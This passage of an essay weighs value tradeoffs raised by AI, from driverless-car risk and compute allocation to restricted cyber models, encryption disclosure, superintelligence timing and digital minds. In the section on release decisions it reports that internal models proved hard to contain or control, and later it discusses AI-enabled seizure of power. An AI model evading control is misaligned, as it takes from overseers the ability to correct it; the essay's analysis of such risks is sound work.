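| Stay behind the cyclist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

If the car passes, the first path has the lowest total risk and the second shares the risk more equally. Staying behind is safest for both people, but it takes longer. Geisslinger and colleagues set a maximum acceptable risk, which the car may exceed only when it has no alternative. With a limit of 4, this car would have to wait. A limit of zero would stop it from driving, so designers have to accept some danger to people for the car to travel at all. In Tetlock's terms, this is a taboo tradeoff. Speed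 limits have always involved the same tradeoff, but they don't state the accepted risk as a number.

Geisslinger and colleagues also give somewhat less weight to the safety of people who create danger by breaking traffic rules, partly to discourage pedestrians from stepping into the road in the knowledge that the car will stop. But a child who runs after a ball breaks the same rule, and the software can't make an exception for her because it is designed to ignore age.

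One reason for a self-driving car to protect a cyclist more than its passenger is that the passenger chose the ride and has a steel shell around him. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that designers should consider how vulnerable people are and whether they accepted the risk voluntarily. Customers may want the opposite. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, by Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, reports six surveys in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers at all costs.

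An automated car can reduce the risk to other road users without greatly increasing its own. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, simulated 683 traffic situations. When the software accounted for everyone's risk instead of only the car's, the car's risk rose by 7 to 9 per cent and the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8 to 22 per cent. At one junction, the car waited for another vehicle to pass before turning left, whereas it went first when the software accounted only for its own risk. However, the simulated drivers never reacted to the car, and the researchers had to assume how well those drivers could predict what it would do.

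Waymo has already had to choose how assertively its cars drive. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025, Wall Street Journal) reports that the company tried to make its cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive ones disrupted traffic. A San Francisco man told Bindley that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. Waymo's Chris Ludwick said that driving decisions involve trade-offs and that road rules can conflict. For example, a car stuck behind a parked delivery truck must either block traffic or cross a double yellow line.

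An assertive car benefits its passengers and the drivers behind it, while pedestrians bear most of any added risk. Waymo decides how assertive its cars are, within limits that regulators set. Pedestrians had complaints before this change. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes a journalist who filmed more than a dozen robotaxis driving past as he tried to use a crosswalk. But if Waymo's figures are roughly right, pedestrians are much less likely to be hurt. A dispute about how long a car should wait at a crosswalk is far better than the deaths it replaces, even though pedestrians have little say in it.

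### Computing power: cheap for some uses, scarce for others

Altman's case for building more data centres was that nobody should have to choose between curing cancer and tutoring every student. Prices have since fallen a long way. In July 2026 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that the company had just cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 per cent, and of a stronger one, GPT-5.6 Terra, by 20 per cent. Luna now cost $0.20 per million tokens of input and $1.20 per million tokens of output. (A token is about three-quarters of an English word.)

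If an hour of tutoring uses 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, it costs about five cents at those prices, so 200 hours a year cost about ten dollars. This estimate doesn't measure how well Luna teaches, and many students lack a computer or a reliable connection. But on this estimate, the price of computing power no longer prevents a school from giving each pupil an AI tutor, and doing so diverts very few resources from cancer research.

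Friar also argues that when intelligence gets cheaper, more work becomes worth doing. This is induced demand, and as a seller she welcomes it. After an 80 per cent price cut, the same budget buys five times as many tokens. She reports that engineering work reduced the cost of serving OpenAI's models by 20 per cent. If that were the only saving, serving five times as many tokens would still take four times the computing power.

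People inside the companies were still fighting over compute that autumn. In *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*, an October report in the Wall Street Journal, Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026) write about Noam Shazeer, a leading researcher whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing power in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI.

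Yet in December The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some developers seemed to have rented more servers than they could use. The shortage may have eased in those two months, or both reports may describe the same market. Friar notes that companies must plan infrastructure years before they need it, while demand changes much faster, so one company can have too few servers while another has too many. A start-up's spare servers may also be the wrong kind, or too few, for a large research project.

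Falling prices have largely ended the need to choose between small uses of AI, such as tutoring one more student, but companies still have to choose between the largest ones. Whoever runs the company makes that choice, which benefits the favoured project at the expense mostly of researchers who have to wait. Shazeer's disappointment wasn't a tragedy, but the choice would be more serious if the project that lost out would have saved lives or made AI safer. Outsiders usually can't tell whether it would have.

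Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI down by having companies spend less of their computing power on research that makes models more capable and more on serving customers. In their illustration, capability research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute, while customers' share rises from about a fifth to 51 per cent. Customers would get more than twice as much compute without any new data centres.

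Under the proposal, each company would log what its chips were doing, classify the work and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Dean and Larsen would count research that improves both safety and capability as capability research, since companies could otherwise label almost anything as safety research. They think basic logging would be too easy to cheat, but stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Their percentages are examples, and nobody has yet shown that the auditing would work.

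Such a shift would benefit today's users, and everyone else if slower progress is safer. People who need something only a stronger model could provide, such as a new treatment, would wait longer. The companies would at first decide whether to take part, though Dean and Larsen want regulation to follow. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) accept that the world may need to coordinate a slowdown. They also list "making tradeoffs" among the jobs that would remain for people, nine months after Altman wrote that no one wants to choose between uses.

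### Who may use a model that finds software flaws

Some choices exist only because models have become so capable, and in these cases wider access can increase the danger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a plan for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. That skill helps both people who repair flaws and people who exploit them. Anthropic kept the model from the public and offered it to about a dozen launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than forty other organisations that maintain important software. This gave them a chance to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

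Anthropic chose the partners, who gained a head start along with the many people who use their products. Anthropic gained customers and a reputation for care. Small companies, hospitals and volunteers whose software none of the partners maintained had to wait, and they would suffer most if attackers obtained a comparable model early.

Giving vaccines to nurses first has a similar justification, since it also protects their patients. Repairing a web browser likewise protects people who have no part in Glasswing. But a repair can also endanger anyone who is slow to install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Maintainers also have to check each reported flaw and write the repair, so if a model finds flaws faster than they can repair them, their time limits how many get fixed.

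OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber lets individual security workers apply by proving who they are. This reaches more of the people Glasswing left out, but it also gives impostors more chances to get in. Better ways of checking identity and detecting misuse would reduce this conflict, as would software with fewer flaws, but neither company can avoid it by buying more computers.

In June 2026 the American government began to make some of these decisions itself. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to thirty days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models,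 which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

If the withdrawn models were dangerous, withdrawing them protected the public for nineteen days. Anthropic's customers lost the use of the models, and some may have been using them to repair software. There is a good case for letting a government make such decisions, since a company profits from releasing its product and voters can remove a government. That case is weaker when the government doesn't disclose its reasons. In *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), The Information reported that officials were still withholding details in early November. Patients who questioned Britain's liver score had a similar problem, since they could hardly dispute a decision when nobody would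 explain its basis.

### Whether to publish a weakness in encryption

Encryption protects bank payments, medical records and private messages. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the companies said they had found weaknesses and told the government about them. They also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating with it, but the companies' statement did not announce a pause.

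Researchers who find a flaw in a single product usually tell its maker privately, then publish after a deadline meant to give the maker time to repair it. This is harder with a widely used encryption method, because thousands of organisations may have built it into devices that they rarely update. If researchers publish the weakness, all of these organisations can learn that they need to start replacing the method, but attackers also learn where to look. Secrecy helps the defenders only if somebody prepares a replacement and nobody else finds the weakness in the meantime. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption, so a longer delay exposes more messages.

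Secrecy benefits the few who know about the weakness, including the NSA, whose job is to break other countries' codes as well as to protect American ones. Everyone who relies on the weak method bears the risk without knowing it. The companies and the government decide together whether to publish, and the NSA's two jobs give it a reason to favour secrecy even where publishing would make ordinary users safer.

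The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). This seems right about research, which is also how people find replacements, but it helps less in deciding when to publish a particular weakness. A short delay does little harm if a secure replacement exists and organisations can install it within months. If replacement will take ten years, they need an early warning, though perhaps without the details of the attack.

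More capable AI could shorten this conflict by designing new methods and rewriting old software to use them. It could also restart the conflict repeatedly by finding weaknesses in the new methods.

### Release, hold back or use internally

A company can also withhold a model from outsiders entirely. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. According to Axios, these models were far more powerful than the public ones, and internal tests had shown they were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others said training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

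| Option | Who gains | Who bears the risk or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Release the model widely | Customers and the company | Anyone the model harms, directly or through a user |
| Use it only internally | The company and its research | Staff and the public, who may not know what the model can do |
| Stop using it | Anyone it would have harmed | People it would have helped, and investors |

Company executives decide between these options, although governments can block a release. Internal use keeps a model away from criminals, but a model that is hard to control can be dangerous even if outsiders can't use it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Internal use also gives one company abilities that nobody else has and few people can examine. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

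An AI company builds the model that it then can't comfortably release or withhold, whereas a hospital with one kidney and two patients did not cause either patient's illness. Ruth Marcus's duty to avoid creating conflicts would therefore apply to the company earlier, when it decides whether to train the model. The company can fairly reply that nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists, but that reply gets weaker each time a new model proves harder to control than the last one.

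Whether any of this is tragic depends on what the company would withhold. If the model could help cure a disease, people might die waiting for it, as they did when dialysis places were scarce. If it would mainly write software faster, holding it back would mean losing money and convenience, and a serious risk to other people should outweigh that loss.

### Recent events and interested witnesses

Most of these decisions date from 2026, so nobody yet knows how they will turn out. Dialysis looked affordable in its first years, but the number of patients kept growing for decades. The evidence also comes largely from the companies themselves, or from employees speaking to reporters. Employees know more than outsiders, but the worried ones may be more willing to talk. Outsiders can't test the statement that a secret weakness poses no immediate threat.

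The evidence on driverless cars is much better, because regulators require crash reports and human drivers provide a comparison, but it covers only one company, Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other operators don't publish their driverless mileage, so their crash rates per mile can't be calculated. Cruise, another robotaxi company, ended its driverless service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Waymo's results may therefore show what a careful company can achieve, but offer little evidence of what happens when many companies compete.

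Nobody has a comparable group for the decisions about access and release. Researchers might be able to check whether, during the nineteen days in June when Anthropic's customers lost access to its two strongest models, organisations that had relied on them repaired software flaws more slowly than those that hadn't. They would need records that the companies hold, and nineteen days may be too short to show a difference. Testing whether the withdrawal prevented any attacks would be even harder, because there would be no record of attacks that never happened.

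## Arguments about advanced AI: where value conflicts would move

Nobody has yet observed advanced AI, so arguments about it depend on their premises, which are often easier to test than the conclusions.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes perhaps the strongest case that advanced AI would ease moral conflicts as well as shortages. In *AI Prospects* (2025), he predicts that advances in automation, robotics and software will bring abundance and "better trade-offs among security, openness, and privacy". At present, a government may have to choose between watching everyone and failing to detect a terrorist who is making a virus. *Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) proposes a middle way called structured transparency, in which AI searches data for signs of a particular threat while other tools hide irrelevant details, limit how many searches anyone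 can run and block improper questions. In a simple version, software might read every order placed with companies that make DNA and report only those that match a dangerous pathogen.

Bluetooth contact-tracing apps similarly eased the conflict between health and privacy. But someone still has to decide what counts as a threat, and a government that can change what the software searches for can use it to find critics as easily as terrorists. AI may be able to prove that the software does exactly what its designers specified, but not that they specified the right thing.

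Drexler's other argument, in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), is that if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources, cooperating would be a safer way to get rich than fighting. Suppose two rival countries have one unit of wealth each, and AI raises the total to 2,000. If they share it equally, each country's wealth doubles about ten times. A country that fought and took everything would gain only one more doubling. If every doubling is worth the same to it, and the loser keeps its original unit, fighting makes sense only with a better than 91 per cent chance of winning, even if the war destroys nothing. This assumes that each country trusts the other to share, and a country that expects to be shut out may attack first.

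Sharing with the poor would also become cheap. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) imagine an economy so large that 5 per cent of it would give everyone on earth $40,000 a year. The world economy would have to grow to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. They add that if a country could end world poverty with 0.1 per cent of its income, it would hardly matter whether it gave 0.1 per cent or 10, as long as it gave something. But low cost doesn't guarantee that the poor will get what they need. Insulin has been cheap to make for decades, and children in poor countries still die without it.

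In Deep Utopia (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a future in which technology is about as good as it can get, people govern themselves sensibly, and nobody needs to work. He asks what would still give life a purpose, since machines could also take over much of what people do outside work. For example, if a robot could raise a child better than her parents could, they might have to choose between doing what is best for her and raising her themselves. Scarcity doesn't cause that conflict, though most parents with a baby in a neonatal unit would prefer it to the one they face. Bostrom assumes good government from the start, so his book can't show that greater capability would produce it.

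### When to build it

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people should launch superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every field. An early launch might go wrong and kill everyone, but during a delay, people the AI could have saved would keep dying. About 170,000 people now die every day. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

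His first model compares launching immediately with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

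which is true whenever *x* is below 97 per cent. This startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If successful AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

His second model allows for waiting while researchers make the AI safer. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*),

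where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* measures how fast the risk falls. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch should come when the risk reaches 18.6 per cent. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, that takes 9.4 years.

| | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years |
|---|---|---|
| People who die before the launch | 0% | 21% |
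| Risk that the launch kills everyone | 50% | 18.6% |
| Chance that someone alive today gets the long life | 50% | 64% |

Waiting much longer would do more harm than good. At a risk of 20 per cent, another year of research lowers the risk by two percentage points. But in the model 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and they would have had an 80 per cent chance of surviving the launch, so their deaths lower the expected share of survivors by the same two percentage points.

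The model's annual death rate of 2.5 per cent is too high, though. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, because most people are still far from old age. At that rate, the formula gives a launch when the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent, which takes roughly twenty years. That is probably too long, since people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged, but it suggests that 9.4 years is too short.

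People of different ages would also want different launch dates. A man of eighty might have a one-in-twenty chance of dying this year, so by the same rule he should want the launch once the risk falls to about 32 per cent, in roughly four years. A healthy woman of twenty already has the low death rate that the AI would bring about in the model, so launching this year wouldn't lengthen her life, and her best date is decades away. If Bostrom's premises hold, this is a tragic tradeoff, because an early launch may take nearly her whole life from her and a late one lets him die of something the AI could have cured. Bostrom accepts that such conflicts exist, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, who are often old or ill, favours an earlier launch.

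The 1955 polio vaccine is a closer medical parallel than surgery because officials were deciding for millions of people at once. Faulty batches gave some children polio, but parents could refuse the vaccine, and officials could withdraw the bad batches and learn from the mistake, whereas nobody could opt out of a failed launch of advanced AI. Bostrom and colleagues describe a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the risk. They conclude that fairness requires giving her a share of the benefits if the launch goes well, which is reasonable but would not help her if it goes badly.

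In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Anyone who also cares about future generations has a strong reason to wait longer, because extinction would prevent all of those lives. One reader predicted that people would quote the paper as vague support for speeding up. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse its viewpoint, all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

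Bostrom advises reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because he expects safety research to go fastest once there is a real system to study. A company could do this only if it had a lead over its competitors, and he puts current leads at a few months. It would also have to want to pause. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) concludes that selfish people who want to survive should accept bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. If so, giving everyone better safety techniques might not make the world safer, since a reckless developer could use them to reduce the danger to a level that only he finds acceptable.

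### Goods that growth can't multiply

Suppose the launch succeeds and everyone's income rises a thousandfold. People would still be bidding for the same stretch of seafront. AI could design taller buildings and better virtual beaches, which would satisfy many of them, but a pilgrim who wants to pray at a particular shrine won't accept a copy. Spending more money doesn't easily increase the supply of land or of donated kidneys. People who miss out on the seafront can live inland, though, so they don't face the risk of death that patients without a kidney do.

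Status is a positional good, so it is even harder to supply. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), one of the Better Futures essays by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleagues, describes someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than his rival. People can reduce this conflict by competing at different things, since a mediocre chess player may be the best tenor in his choir. Losing a contest for status is disappointing, but it rarely wrongs anyone.

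Bostrom and colleagues point out that wages have always been more equal than income from property. If machines do most of the work, ownership will matter much more, because a larger share of income will go to whoever owns the machines. A person with no property and no saleable skills could then go hungry in an economy that could feed her a million times over.

Before 1972, some Americans with kidney failure were in a similar position, because they lacked only the money for treatment. Congress solved that problem by voting to pay. A 5 per cent tax would solve this one even more easily, but the owners might be able to refuse to pay it. Governments have always needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, who could strike, rebel or refuse to shoot. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without wide support. Its leaders could then keep more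 of what the country produced, even if sharing it would cost them very little.

For most people, the wish for power is easier to satisfy than the wish for status. Bostrom and colleagues think nearly everyone would rather be certain of running their own life than have a one-in-ten chance of running ten people's lives. If they are right, a society could give most people the power they care about most. But it couldn't satisfy the few who want to rule others, and they are the most likely to try to seize control of advanced AI.

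### Minds that can multiply

New claimants kept appearing in the history of dialysis, but the number of people with kidney failure limited how many there could be. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider claimants with no such limit. They suppose that some future software could have experiences and interests that matter morally, as a person's do. Anyone with enough computers could then copy such a mind as easily as a file.

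Shulman and Bostrom call a being that gets far more well-being out of resources than any human could a super-beneficiary. A digital mind might qualify because it needs no food or housing, because it thinks thousands of times faster than a human and so fits many years of experience into one, or because its designers gave it a greater capacity for pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If each month of life counts equally, the choice is between 120 months of digital life and one month of human life.

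Even people who reject that sort of calculation would face a hard choice. Suppose that ten billion people each receive $40,000 a year from a fund that pays out $400 trillion a year, and that a million digital minds have an equal right to it. If the minds double in number every month and the fund doesn't grow, the equal share falls below $400 within twenty months, which is too little for people to live on, though enough for digital minds. If every mind also has a vote, the digital minds soon outvote people in every election. Society would have to let people starve, treat the digital minds as lesser beings, or restrict their reproduction in a way that most people would resent if the state did it to them.

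*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* accuses Shulman and Bostrom of confusing the claim that one digital mind could benefit more than a human from the same resources with the claim that a vast number of them could together outweigh humanity. The distinction matters because many people would let a large group outvote a small one but would not let a small benefit to each of a trillion minds outweigh one person's life. It makes no difference to the fund, though, because the number of minds alone is enough to exhaust it.

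Shulman and Bostrom think that limits on copying digital minds could be fair. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, the law would surely require them to show that they could support the children. If someone made copies of herself before an election, she might have to share her one vote with them. These rules would apply to humans and digital minds alike, so they wouldn't depend on anyone having lower moral status.

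The older and diabetic patients who began to get dialysis in the 1970s are the closest parallel to digital minds, since earlier rules had ignored their claims too. But those patients already existed and were dying, while digital minds would exist only because somebody made them. Ruth Marcus's duty to avoid creating conflicts would therefore apply to the makers. They could build fewer minds with strong claims, or none, or build minds that are happy for humans to keep their property. Shulman and Bostrom take this last option seriously but find it troubling, because people would object to parents who engineered a child to accept a lower place.

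All of this depends on whether software can have experiences, and nobody knows how to test that. If people wrongly deny that digital minds can suffer, they may mistreat trillions of them, but if they wrongly believe it, they may take food and energy from human beings for the sake of machines that feel nothing.

### Who sets the values

One hopeful view is that it doesn't much matter who decides what advanced AI should aim at, because AI advisers would correct people's mistakes until they all agreed. Forethought was surprised by how many readers of earlier drafts thought even a global dictator would probably work out what was best and do it.

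Forethought replies that greater capability may drive people further apart. Almost everyone now agrees on the value of health and wealth, which are useful for nearly any purpose. Once people have plenty of both, they have to decide what to use them for. While medicine was poor, someone who thinks only pleasure matters could campaign for the same hospitals as someone who thinks well-being consists of getting what you want. With greater capability, the first might want to turn her descendants into creatures in constant bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would regard as a disaster.

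Better advice might not bring people's values back together. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their goals, and people may choose AI advisers in the same way. Forethought also argues that convergence is doubtful whether or not there is an objective moral truth. If there is one, it may be strange enough that people who learn it don't want to act on it. If there isn't, people who start from different values have no particular reason to end up with the same ones.

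People may also disagree about whether humans should stay in charge. A *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who think a future run by AI successors would contain nothing we care about with people who think a great future has to be radically different from the present. Both groups want to prevent a catastrophe, so they can work together for now, but they would be opposed once they had prevented it.

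Patients who disliked the values behind the British liver score could turn to a charity, the newspapers and eventually a review committee, but these remedies depended on officials who had to listen. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarises the philosopher's view that a laboratory whose AI began to improve itself could quickly gain a lead equivalent to many years over its rivals. If its leaders built their own values into AI that then ran the police and the courts, outsiders might be unable to make them change anything. Voting would be safer, though Forethought notes that a majority may ban something that matters little to it but a great deal to a minority.

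### Does wealth make compromise cheap?

People who can't agree may still be able to divide resources so that everyone gets most of what they want. Drexler's argument against fighting assumes that each extra unit of wealth matters less than the one before. To see how much the argument depends on this assumption, suppose two groups divide 100 units of resources. For a group whose gains flatten as it gets more, let *x* units satisfy a fraction *x* ÷ (*x* + 1) of what it wants, so that one unit satisfies half and nine units satisfy 90 per cent. For a group whose gains grow in proportion, let *x* units satisfy *x* per cent.

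| | Division of resources | First group satisfied | Second group satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups' gains flatten | 50 and 50 | 98% | 98% |
| Only the first group's gains flatten | 9 and 91 | 90% | 91% |
| Both groups' gains grow in proportion | 50 and 50 | 50% | 50% |

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital minds would get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent. Total well-being would be almost as high as if the minds got everything, and because the economy would be so large, ordinary people might still get more than 90 per cent of what they could want.

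If the total grows from 100 to 100,000 units, a group whose gains level off can be 99 per cent satisfied with 99 units. That is less than a thousandth of the total, so the other group gives up little by letting it have them. But if both groups' gains grow in proportion to what they receive, growth doesn't ease the conflict. With an even split, each group is a thousand times richer but still has only half of what it could have had, and giving up another hundredth of the total is as great a loss as before. A group that wants to create as many happy lives as possible would be in this position, as would a man who wants as many shrines to himself as possible.

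It is hard to know how common such wants would be. Most people today seem to care far more about having a comfortable life than about having twice as much, which supports Drexler's view. But if extra personal wealth quickly came to matter little to everyone, the very rich should already be giving most of their money away. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their investments, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent. Some may plan to give later, so this is only weak evidence. People may also develop new and more expensive wants once they can afford them.

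Groups with different values may be able to do better than simply dividing things between them. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that are possible because people have different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares a great deal about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor and doesn't think animals matter. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to the poor if he stops eating meat, and both think the trade makes the world better. Paired kidney exchanges work in much the same way, except that everyone involved already agrees that more transplants are good.

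On a larger scale, people with conventional values might take the Milky Way, and people who want to create as much happiness as possible might take the other galaxies. Dividing space would also help two of the three religious groups whose temples could not share one site, if each would accept its own planet. It would not help the third group if that group thinks there should be no temples anywhere. Forethought observes that people with similar values may find it hardest to trade. Two believers who agree that worship matters most but disagree about which god to worship have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

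Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul has given up meat, and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. AI could help with the first problem. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* describes systems that could check whether people are keeping an agreement, and others that could search for bargains nobody had thought of. The second problem is harder, because no monitoring system can observe what Paul would have done without the deal.

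Trade also rewards bad behaviour. Someone who doesn't care about animals could start eating meat so that Victoria will pay him to stop. Ord replies that if people came to believe such offers made things worse, they would stop making them. That seems right about offers, but it doesn't address threats. Someone who cares only about shrines could build a vast factory farm and demand resources in return for not opening it, and refusing to trade wouldn't protect Victoria. Forethought thinks that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy much of the value of the future, especially if suffering matters more than happiness or takes fewer resources to produce. More capable AI would make both contracts and threats more reliable, so wealth is likely to let people compromise with little sacrifice only where some authority can prevent extortion.

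### Where the medical comparison breaks down

Experience in medicine suggests that when one shortage ends, we should look for what will run short next. When hospitals had enough ventilators, they ran short of nurses. Advanced AI might be different, since it could do the nursing, design the machines and run the factories that build more computers. Shortages of skill, which lasted longest in medicine, might be among the first to end. Energy, raw materials and land would then limit growth, along with anything that people insist on getting from another human being. The history of dialysis and transplantation is therefore a poor guide to how long a shortage of AI services would last, but a reasonable guide to what happens with goods that AI can't make.

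People also had time to respond to medical shortages. Critics, patients and engineers had twelve years between Scribner's shunt and the vote in Congress. Bostrom and colleagues note that international norms and institutions usually take years or decades to develop. If digital minds doubled every month, there would be no time for any of this, and the first rules might be permanent. A transplant committee can change a bad rule for next year's patients, but a company or government that gives a self-improving system the wrong aims may not get a second attempt. Quick action might also end some shortages before anyone had to choose between claimants, as nearly happened with HIV drugs.

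Finally, dialysis kept people alive without changing what they wanted. Forethought expects that advanced technology could let people alter their own natures, some slightly and others until they were no longer recognisably human. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that meat-eaters might alter their sense of taste to prefer food that harms no animals. If someone chooses this for himself, his pleasure no longer conflicts with an animal's life, and it's hard to see who has lost anything.

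It would be very different if somebody else made the change. A ruler short of land could make people content with less of it, and surveys would then show no conflict. British family doctors did something a little like this, probably in good faith, when they told older patients that nothing could be done for their failing kidneys. Those patients stopped asking for dialysis, but they needed it as much as the patients who got it.
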